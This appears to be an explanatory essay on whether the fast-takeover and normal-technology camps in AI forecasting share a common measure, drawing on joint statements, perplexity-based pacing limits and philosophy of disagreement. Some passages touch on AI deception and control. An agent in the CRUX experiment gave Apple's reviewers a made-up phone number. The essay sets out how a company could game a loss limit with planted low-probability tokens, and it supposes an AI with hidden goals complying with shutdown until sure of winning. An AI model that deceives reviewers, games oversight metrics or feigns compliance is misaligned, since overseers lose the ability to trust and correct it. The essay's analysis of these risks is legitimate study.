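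Claims about recursive self-improvement are also hard to test because the term has more than one meaning. Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind named it as a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He meant that AI helps to build its successors. In July Narayanan had said that the normal-technology framework holds unless and until some discontinuity comes along, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. If the term covers any AI help with building the next model, recursive self-improvement has already begun without an obvious discontinuity. But DeepMind's own figures on code changes suggest that the company hasn't reached recursive self-improvement in the stricter sense of a loop that runs without people.

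## What has been tried to find a common measure?

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop attended by Thomas Larsen, Sayash Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini. Larsen and Kapoor came from opposite camps, and Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had not worked on either side's main text. They spent two days looking for a prediction about the next few years on which the two camps strongly disagreed, so that both sides could wait and see who was right.

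The two sides couldn't find a common measure. In the joint statement that followed, published in Asterisk, the signatories report that their predictions for the next few years "overlap quite substantially", although they disagree "wildly" about the long term. The search seems to have failed because the two theories predict much the same things until AI is close to automating AI research, and better communication can't produce a test where the predictions agree.

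### What both sides could sign

Carlini, who was in neither camp, wrote the first draft of the statement, using conversations at the workshop, at a conference called the Curve and elsewhere. The other five signatories, who included members of both camps, then revised it a few times until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

Some of the claims that survived describe the present, such as the claim that nobody has solved alignment. Others set a lower limit, depend on strong AGI arriving, or concern only what is possible. The rest are recommendations. The signatories want AI developers to disclose their safety measures, whistleblowers and independent safety researchers to have stronger protection, and governments to hire enough experts to follow what the companies are doing.

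In several places the two camps could sign the same sentence only by recording what each of them understood by it.

| What both camps signed | Fast-takeover camp | Normal-technology camp |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Agrees "only barely" | Doesn't expect it any time soon |
| AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | Something more important than any earlier technology will quickly follow | It will mostly follow the path of earlier general-purpose technologies |
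| Most existing benchmarks will saturate soon | Some of them show how close AI is to automating AI research | Saturation doesn't mean the underlying work is easy to automate |
| Secret, rapid gains in AI capability would be dangerous | Automating AI research could well cause them | A lack of real-world data could hold them back |

Both camps understand the sentences in the first column. They differ over why each is true and what will happen next, so if strong AGI hasn't arrived by 2029, both will have been right for different reasons.

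The recommendations don't have this problem, because people can support a law for different reasons. Two months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had written in AI as Normal Technology that common ground on policy mattered more than shared beliefs. They also warned that even the easy policies would be very hard to put into practice.

### Metrics for telling the two futures apart

The signatories ended the statement by promising metrics that would help show which future is coming before it arrives, and said they were already working on them together.

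A reader of the statement suggested some questions that researchers would have to answer with such metrics. Suppose that by 2027 AI does 60–70% of the tasks in AI research, while people still supply the creative ideas. Would AI still count as a normal technology, or would this be enough to start the acceleration that the *AI 2027* team expects? The reader also asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether they thought AI would need 10,000 examples or only 10 to learn to book complicated trips. Researchers could measure both quantities, but it is harder to get each camp to commit beforehand to what a given result would mean.

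Narayanan and Kapoor's own project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), could help. It runs AI agents through benchmarks, and in September 2025 they announced a plan to turn it into an early-warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They think that reaching such a threshold won't always be enough for transformation, and they stress that HAL measures the present and doesn't predict anything. In their view, much of the effort put into forecasting AI is misdirected because nobody has good ways of resolving the forecasts.

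The fast-takeover camp would see a HAL warning as another sign of rapidly rising capabilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor would treat it as the start of the test of how long firms take to change. Both could use the date of the warning without having to define AGI.

The closest thing to the promised metrics seems to be CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues introduced in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. Its 17 researchers come from universities, government, industry and civil society, and have "a range of expectations about the future of AI". None of the *AI 2027* signatories is among them, so CRUX isn't the joint product promised in the statement.

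For the first CRUX experiment, the researchers asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent took 45 minutes to make a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The agent made two errors. It forgot where to find its login details, so a person had to help, and it gave Apple's reviewers a made-up phone number. The experiment cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. Most of the rest was spent on having the agent check every five minutes whether Apple had replied. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before publishing the result, because spammers might soon be able to submit thousands of apps this way.

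An experiment like this can give early warning by showing that something is possible, but it is much less useful for measuring how fast AI is improving. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers can't easily reproduce such tests, and that results may vary more between runs than between agents.

CRUX has also tested whether agents can do AI research, the ability that matters most to the fast-takeover camp. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are very little evidence. Still, Narayanan is a co-author, so the normal-technology camp is now helping to measure an ability it used to treat as a side issue.

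### Shared goals and long conversations

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND look for agreement about goals instead of forecasts. They argue that to benefit from AI, people must be able to live alongside it while keeping "meaningful agency", and rival powers must be stable enough for anyone to build such a world. Each condition, they argue, depends on the other. They hope this will turn a polarised debate into work on concrete strategies. RAND's centre on the geopolitics of AGI also seeks common ground that "moves beyond definitional disagreements".

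Both camps could accept these goals without agreeing on any date. But "meaningful agency" is about as open to interpretation as "control". The chief executive who accepted 98 of an AI adviser's 100 recommendations might or might not have it. The camps would disagree about definitions again as soon as somebody had to judge whether a strategy had worked.

An earlier adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views investigate their disagreement together, tried to change the participants' minds about AI risk. According to Koçak and colleagues, small groups of experts held structured discussions for months, which "still yielded little convergence". But the results are useful to other people because they suggest that the experts disagreed mainly about causes, forecasts and the nature of intelligence and control, rather than about morality.

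A recent conversation came closer to a common measure. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) expected a debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Mechanize, but was surprised by how much they agreed on. They mainly disagreed about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

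Those two probabilities give a sceptic and a believer a common measure of their disagreement. If the intelligence explosion happens, the likelihood ratio will be at least 2.5 in Kokotajlo's favour (0.5/0.2). If it doesn't, the ratio will be at most 0.625 (0.5/0.8), which favours Erdil. The two would still have to agree on what counts as an intelligence explosion, and Erdil isn't in the normal-technology camp in the narrow sense.

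### A single number for capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that all AI developers could use. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most methods in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a model to predict text. If so, how well a model predicts text should be a good guide to how advanced it is.

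This first stage of training, called pretraining, teaches the model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To test the model, developers give it a text that it hasn't seen before and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. The average over all *N* tokens is the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Perplexity is e raised to the power L, where L is the loss. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity.

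overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists Pachocki's main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Assuming that these figures use the formula above, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when losses reach 0.68 to 0.70.

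Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November, calling perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

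METR's finding of a sevenfold acceleration rests on OpenAI's figures for how well 13 models predicted the same text from the company's own code. According to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

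### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The most serious problem is that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks such as coding and get feedback on their attempts. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports the figures that Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

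Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated the size of this gap for models that anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability scores still rose about half as fast as for the best downloadable models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

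Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Two days earlier, three members of the fast-takeover camp, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), had given the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give a probability of zero to any token containing a Z.

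An auditor would spot that immediately, but a company could do something less obvious. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70 and the minimum allowed is 0.75. The company trains the model to give the correct token a probability of about 10⁻²⁶ in one case out of every thousand. Each of these mistakes adds about 60 to the total loss, so the average rises by 0.06 to 0.76, which is within the limit. The model still predicts the other 99.9% of the text just as well.

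Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to cause misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes some related measures, including how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power.

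Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI down. They think existing models may already predict well enough for further training alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They also worry that companies would keep finding better methods during the limit and then progress very quickly once it ended.

### Does a shared number settle anything?

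Everyone in this exchange seems to accept OpenAI's figures, so they share a measure, but they disagree about what caused the change. A forum user called gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. This would produce the same bend in the curve even if AI had contributed nothing. The curve alone can't show which explanation is right, although a similar bend at other companies would make gw's less likely.

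People also disagree about what will follow, even when they agree on the cause. Another METR report, on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, shows this. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from it that progress at Anthropic is probably already twice as fast as before AI contributed much. This corresponds to an AI R&D progress multiplier of about 3, which *AI 2027* forecast for January 2027. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

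In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely accepts METR's findings and treats the report as evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. But Tadepalli argues that the report doesn't show that an automated researcher could then build AI that matches top experts in every other field, which might require data that AI companies don't have. Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down.

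The two camps can agree on one probability and still move further apart on another, as an invented example shows. Suppose new evidence convinces both camps that the chance of AI automating AI research by 2030 is 80%, up from 40%. The fast-takeover camp thinks there is a 90% chance that superintelligence would follow, so its overall estimate rises from 36% to 72%. The normal-technology camp puts that chance at 5%, so its overall estimate rises from 2% to 4%. Both have doubled their estimates, as they should, but the gap between them has grown from 34 percentage points to 68.

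The same problem affects the choice of a limit. Pachocki admits that a given loss doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability. This hardly bothers Larsen and colleagues, who think companies should slow down now in any case. But people who aren't convinced of that would need to know what a model can do at a loss of 0.70 that it couldn't do at 0.76. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to the whole approach, because a limit on pretraining applies long before anyone deploys the model. They might also ask how a capability could be "transformative" before deployment.

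The same measure can also give very different results in different settings. Many forecasters measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on benchmarks with figures for real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The trend in *AI 2027* gave a task length more than 110 times either company's figure. These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about benchmarks. They are also a problem for the fast-takeover camp, because they come from the work that camp expects AI to automate first.

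Perplexity might be more useful as the condition in a forecast than as a measure of who is right. Each camp could say now what it expects two years after some company's model reaches a loss of 0.69 on an agreed text. The forecast could cover how much faster that company's research is going and the share of American work hours in which AI assists. The fast-takeover camp would presumably give a much higher figure for the research speedup, and perhaps for both. The camps would need to agree only on the text and on how to check for cheating, and Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could provide the text fairly easily.

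## Is this incommensurability, or another kind of disagreement?

The two camps can look at the same surveys, benchmark scores and loss curves and still disagree. Incommensurability is one of several explanations philosophers have for arguments that continue after people agree on the facts. It matters which explanation is right, because defining a word can end a dispute about its meaning but not a disagreement about what will happen.

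### Taking the words away

William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

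The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. Cohnitz (2020) writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. The Census Bureau's new survey question could easily start one, because it uses "Super Intelligence" as the Bureau's new name for AI. Two people might argue about whether a quarter of American firms use superintelligence until one of them read the question and saw that the term meant AI.

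Most disputes are harder to classify, and Chalmers has a test for them. Both sides stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, and look for a sentence they still disagree about in the remaining vocabulary. The sentence has to be part of the original dispute, which roughly means that they would accept the original claim if they agreed the sentence was true, and reject it if they agreed the sentence was false. If the sentence contains another suspicious word, they ban that one too. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about the world, and otherwise it was probably verbal.

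The test can fail if a language has no other words for stating the disagreement. If "good" were a language's only moral term, people who banned it could no longer state their moral disagreements, but they would still have them.

Some people in the fast-takeover camp might accept the sentence "AGI will be built by 2030 and humans will lose control", while Narayanan and Kapoor would reject it. The words to ban are "AGI" and "control", along with related words such as "superintelligence", "takeover" and "rogue". "Built" should also be banned, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't think AGI is something a company can finish in a laboratory. Even "and" is ambiguous. Most readers will assume it means that people lose control because of AGI, but it could simply join two separate predictions, and it's unclear whether 2030 is the deadline for both.

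The table gives four replacements. The answers are inferences from what the camps have published.

| Sentence without the banned words | Fast-takeover camp | Normal-technology camp |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030, some company has an AI system that does virtually all mental work as well as the best experts, and learns new jobs as well as they do, even if nobody outside has used it | Divided: in August 2026 Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's about 2033 | Very unlikely |
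| By the end of 2030, AI does most of the work that people were paid to do in 2025 | Possible, if the system in the first row arrives early | Very unlikely |
| If a company has such a system, a time will come when no government or company is able to shut down the most capable AI | A serious danger | Very unlikely |
| Most organisations that use AI fail to limit its access, monitor it or undo its mistakes | Plausible, but not the main danger | Avoidable, because badly supervised AI loses money |

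Plenty of disagreement remains, so the original dispute wasn't only about words. The prediction in the first row also divides the fast-takeover camp. Lifland would bet against it, as would Narayanan and Kapoor, though at very different odds.

"Able to" in the third row is also ambiguous and needs to be replaced. A chief executive who would ruin the firm by ignoring its AI adviser is able to ignore it in one sense and unable to in another. A more concrete sentence would be: "If governments ordered the ten largest AI companies to switch off their most capable systems for a week, every one of those systems would be off within a day." Both camps could forecast the result of such a drill. Success would be weak evidence of safety, since an AI with hidden goals might let people switch it off until it was sure of winning. If any of the systems were still running after a day, everyone would be alarmed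 and could explain why without using the word "control".

The claim in the third row doesn't pass Chalmers's test for being part of the original dispute on its own. If both camps came to think it false, they would reject the original sentence, but if they came to think it true, they could still argue about 2030. The first and third rows together do pass. The remaining dispute is therefore over a date and a claim about cause and effect.

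Some invented numbers show how these combine. Suppose one person gives the first row a 60% chance and the third a 40% chance, while another gives them 2% and 5%. Multiplying each person's numbers gives 24% and 0.1% for the whole prediction. If the second person adopted the first person's probability for the date but not for the causal claim, their 0.1% would rise to 3%. If they adopted it for the causal claim but not for the date, it would rise to 0.8%. Resolving either disagreement alone would still leave their probabilities for the whole prediction far apart.

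If the camps' vocabularies were incommensurable, the exercise should have failed. Someone who isn't allowed to use "force" has to explain it with "mass" and "acceleration", which belong to the same cluster of linked terms. Here the replacements use words such as "company", "shut down" and "work", which both camps seem to use in the same way. The weakest replacement is "mental work", because Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one can separate a task from the place where people do it. Another round could replace the phrase with a list of jobs in real settings, such as running a drug trial in a hospital.

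Whether the system in the first row would "really" be AGI before anyone used it is still a purely verbal question. Chalmers suggests asking what depends on the answer. It makes almost no difference to understanding the future of AI. But Chalmers allows that words can matter in law, contracts and politics, where it makes a great difference whether people call something torture.

### Fighting over a word

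Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, imagine two cooks, Oscar and Callie, tasting the same chili. Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They may agree about how it tastes but have different thresholds for "spicy", in which case both are telling the truth. But they still have something to disagree about, because cooks tend to stop adding spice to a dish once they have all called it spicy. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which each cook uses the word in a certain way to argue that people should use it that way.

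"Deployment is not diffusion" is a good example from the AI debate. Narayanan and Kapoor present it as a correction, but it also works as a proposal to reserve "diffusion" for changes in how people live and work. Anyone who accepts the proposal will find it natural to call AI's diffusion slow. Calling AI a "normal technology" similarly encourages officials to use the tools they already have. And if legislators define "loss of control" more broadly, their rules could cover more incidents.

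In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, however, Marques argues that negotiating over words is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. If OpenAI and the Australian government agreed to call the Medicare breach a loss of control, they would still have to decide what the company owed anyone, and they could have had that argument without the phrase.

Some negotiations may never end. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, discussed words like "art" and "democracy", and explained them with an imaginary sport similar to skittles. The sport has no points or referees, and the champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for accuracy and a third for swerve. Each team's supporters call it the true champions and try to win over everyone else with respectable arguments, but no argument can settle the matter.

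On Gallie's account, people use an essentially contested concept to credit something with a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can rank differently, and what counts as achieving it can change unpredictably with circumstances. Each side also knows that others use the word differently, and has to defend its own use against theirs.

Gallie considers the objection that the teams may be playing different games under one name. He answers that they all learned by imitating the same exemplar, an earlier team or tradition that they all accept as showing how the game should be played.

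"Control" comes closer to meeting these conditions than any other disputed word in the AI debate. Almost everyone values it, and its parts include noticing that something is wrong, being able to stop it and knowing who is responsible. But the two sides don't seem to share an exemplar. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on factories and computer security, while the AI Futures Project's model is an intelligence agency looking for traitors. Control is also a means to an end, and a method of control can fail in a way that a style of bowling can't. If AI systems escaped every restriction people put on them, that would end the argument over which restrictions count as control.

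"Takeover" doesn't qualify as a contested concept because nobody in either camp considers it an achievement. "AGI" may qualify for companies that compete to be first, but the two camps mostly use it to describe a danger or a forecast.

### How deep does it go?

Robert Fogelin's *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005, first published in 1985) starts with a shopping trip. The driver wants to pick up the fish last, and the passenger wants to go to the supermarket last so that the ice cream won't melt. They can argue about this because they share much that neither mentions, such as knowledge of the local roads and a dislike of rotten fish. They also agree on how to settle questions of fact, such as by looking up which baseball player hit more triples last year.

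In a deep disagreement, the two sides share too little of this background. Fogelin's example is affirmative action quotas. One side assumes that only individuals can have moral claims, and the other assumes that a group can have a claim against another group. They could agree on all the history and statistics and still disagree just as much. Fogelin calls such background commitments framework propositions, and concludes that no rational procedure can settle a clash between them.

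Later writers have questioned parts of this. Larry Wright separates the modest claim that argument can't settle some disputes from the more radical claim that no rational means can. Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, accepts that some disputes can't be resolved rationally, but suggests that they can depend on a single proposition rather than a whole system of beliefs.

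The AI dispute has some symptoms of a deep disagreement. Sarma and colleagues mention the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion. But Fogelin warns that a disagreement can be heated or unresolved without being deep. Deep disagreements are immune to facts, and this one mostly isn't. Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their dates in response to evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor have said which event would defeat their thesis. Both camps also accept the same adoption surveys and test results, so they have shared records to check claims against.

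A better candidate for a deep disagreement is how certain a government should be before it restricts AI. Someone could agree with Kokotajlo about every probability and still oppose the restrictions he wants, because they share Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that contestable beliefs don't justify restricting people's freedom. This would be a deep disagreement of the small kind that Davson-Galle describes. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions would concentrate power and make society more fragile, and evidence can bear on both claims.

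In 1970 the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos gave another explanation of why people are so slow to change their minds in response to evidence. In his account, a research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its supporters refuse to give up and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, they looked for a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Lakatos called a programme progressive if such adjustments lead to new predictions and some of those come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures.

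The distinction between a hard core and a protective belt fits the two camps fairly well. The hard core of the fast-takeover view seems to be that AI will automate AI research and then far surpass people, while the exact dates belong to the belt. For Narayanan and Kapoor, the core is that capability turns into power only through institutions, which change slowly, and the belt includes how to measure adoption. Moving a median forecast by two years is a legitimate adjustment to the belt. The fast-takeover camp would have a problem if it responded to every delay with a later date and predicted nothing new. Narayanan and Kapoor would also have a problem if they responded to every jump in AI use by measuring it more strictly.

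We can't yet use Lakatos's standard to choose between the two programmes, because their predictions about the next few years are so similar. The standard also has no time limit. Feyerabend objected that a degenerating programme might always recover, so researchers can't use the standard to decide when to give up on one.

### Four words, four diagnoses

None of these philosophers was discussing the two camps, so the diagnoses below are inferences from how the camps use each word.

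| Term | Best diagnosis | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Partly verbal | The camps have a joint definition and agree about the clearest cases. They still disagree about when such a system will exist and whether a laboratory can build it |
| Diffusion | Verbal about the present, with a negotiation over the word | Both can accept every survey once somebody names the measure. Each wants to keep the word for the measure it thinks matters most |
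| Control | Partly verbal, with a forecast underneath | Each uses the word for the methods it expects to work. Agreement about how far AI will surpass its overseers would remove most of the difference |
| Takeover | A real disagreement about sudden seizures, and perhaps local incommensurability about slow ones | Both would recognise a sudden seizure. They classify a gradual loss of power differently and expect different remedies to work |

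The last row contains the best case for Kuhn's term. Suppose that over 20 years AI systems come to run most of a country's economy and government, and its people gradually lose influence. The fast-takeover camp would classify this as a slow takeover and expect ordinary reforms to come too late. The normal-technology camp would classify it as a failure of institutions, which suggests that better institutions could fix it. The two categories overlap and carry incompatible expectations about the same events, much as the Ptolemaic and Copernican categories of "planet" did about Mars. But anyone can ask, in ordinary English, whether voters and courts could reverse the change within ten years. If this is incommensurability, it affects very little of what the camps say to each other.

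### The case for incommensurability, and the case against

A defender of incommensurability could begin with the connections between the terms' meanings. What counts as a takeover depends on what counts as control, and for Narayanan and Kapoor what counts as AGI depends on diffusion. Someone who adopts one side's meaning for one of these words will find it awkward to keep the other side's meaning for another.

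The two camps also have different lists of problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kuhn loss, in which a question that was vital to one tradition becomes obsolete or even unscientific in the next, while a seemingly trivial question becomes important. "What will the world look like in 2045?" is vital to the fast-takeover camp, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't think it has an answer. The question of how a hospital learns to rely on a new tool is close to the centre of their work, but the forecast in *AI 2027* could come true without anyone studying that question.

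The two sides have also misunderstood each other. Alexander mistook a claim about people with laptops for one about evolution. Narayanan and Kapoor read part of the reply to their essay several times and couldn't tell where they agreed with it. These writers are careful and wish each other well, so carelessness or hostility isn't a very good explanation.

The case against incommensurability starts with what the camps have in common. Both write ordinary English for much the same readers, and a paragraph is usually enough to clear up a misunderstanding between them. Sankey observes that if two theories had no content to compare, it would be unclear why anyone needed to choose between them. Narayanan and Kapoor evidently think people need to choose, since they agreed that strong AGI within a decade would count against their view.

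The two camps also signed a joint statement. Carlini wrote the first draft, which described both positions well enough for each side to work from it. Kuhn expected roughly this of a bilingual speaker. Alexander can also argue the other side's case, and has explained how a plateau in AI forecasting would support Narayanan and Kapoor.

A joint statement isn't proof of a common language. Chalmers notes that agreement, like disagreement, can be verbal, when people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. The British prime minister's call for humans to "always retain control" of AI could easily produce such agreement. The joint statement guards against this by recording where its authors' interpretations differ, which they could do only if they understood both.

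The case against incommensurability is stronger. The linked terms and different problem lists are real, but the camps can describe both in words they share. That leaves the misreadings, for which the sociologist Harry Collins has a good explanation. He thinks that incommensurability varies in degree and that people can sometimes overcome it by talking for long enough, which in some fields takes years. Until they notice that they need a translation and work one out, the effect is the same as if no translation were possible. He calls this effective incommensurability.

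On this view, the two camps were effectively incommensurable over "AGI" until they worked out a joint definition in 2025, and over "human" forecasting ability until Narayanan and Kapoor explained whom they meant. Many of their readers may still be in that position, since anyone who has read only *AI 2027*, or only the reply to it, hasn't done any of the translating.

### Does Kuhn's theory apply to the future?

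Kuhn developed his account of incommensurability for established sciences in which one theory replaces another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later extended it to neighbouring specialities that exist at the same time. The two AI camps also exist at the same time, but neither is a speciality within a mature science, and nobody has yet observed most of what they disagree about.

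Sarma and colleagues nevertheless use Kuhn to describe AGI forecasting. They write that its disputes show signs of a "pre-paradigmatic state", in which people lack shared standards for what counts as evidence and which questions to ask. If so, more data may not settle the disputes, which may need a conceptual breakthrough that changes the question. A paragraph later they consider whether the field is in "a Kuhnian crisis".

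Kuhn distinguishes the period before a field has a paradigm, when rival schools each start from their own foundations, from a later crisis, when scientists who share a paradigm keep running into results that it can't explain. AGI forecasting has never had an achievement that everyone accepts as a model, so it can hardly be in a crisis in Kuhn's sense. "Pre-paradigmatic" is closer, but it exaggerates how little the two camps share, since both accept much the same kinds of evidence.

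One of Sarma and colleagues' own examples suggests that new data can do a lot to resolve these disagreements. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30%. In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. People can still argue about how much of the credit belongs to Alpöge, but if the proof counts as AI solving the problem, it favours the higher estimate by a likelihood ratio of 2.7 (0.81/0.3). That comparison doesn't require a new concept of intelligence, even though the gap between the estimates might have looked like a clash between two ideas of intelligence.

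The future differs from Kuhn's examples in a more basic way, because forecasts can help make themselves true, which his theory hardly covers. Mars moves the same way whatever astronomers say. But Moore's Law began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving, and the industry turned it into a plan. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since any company that fell behind the curve would lose to its competitors. Similarly, investors who believe *AI 2027* may pay for the computers it describes, and governments that believe Narayanan and Kapoor may strengthen the institutions that are supposed to keep AI's effects slow.

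### Two ways to misuse the diagnosis

People can use talk of worldviews as an excuse for not answering objections. Narayanan and Kapoor came close to doing this when they declined to reply to Alexander point by point. Their guide answers several of the arguments, but on human forecasting it concentrates on the remark about the savanna, the weakest part of Alexander's reply. Anyone who says that an objection comes from a different worldview should also restate it in their own terms and answer it.

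Explanations based on temperament are worse, because they leave no argument to answer. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, attributed the difference between AI's optimists and pessimists to mood, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". The investor Marc Andreessen called the pessimists "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists". Either man could be right about some people's moods or motives, but the probability that an AI company will lose the ability to shut down its systems doesn't depend on them.

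Fogelin asks why people shouldn't use mere persuasion from the start, if some arguments will end in it anyway. The answer is that people who argue normally claim to rely on common ground, and others can hold them to that claim. A camp that declares the disagreement too deep for argument gives up this way to hold its opponents to account, and frees itself from the same obligation.

The opposite mistake is to force one side's vocabulary on the other. An interviewer who asks Narayanan for the year in which a company will build AGI assumes that AGI is something a company builds. Recording his objection to the question as "after 2075" would turn it into a forecast. A critic makes the same mistake in reverse by judging *AI 2027* on whether dentists use chatbots. The interviewer would do better to describe the system without naming it, ask when a company will have one, and ask separately what would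 happen next.
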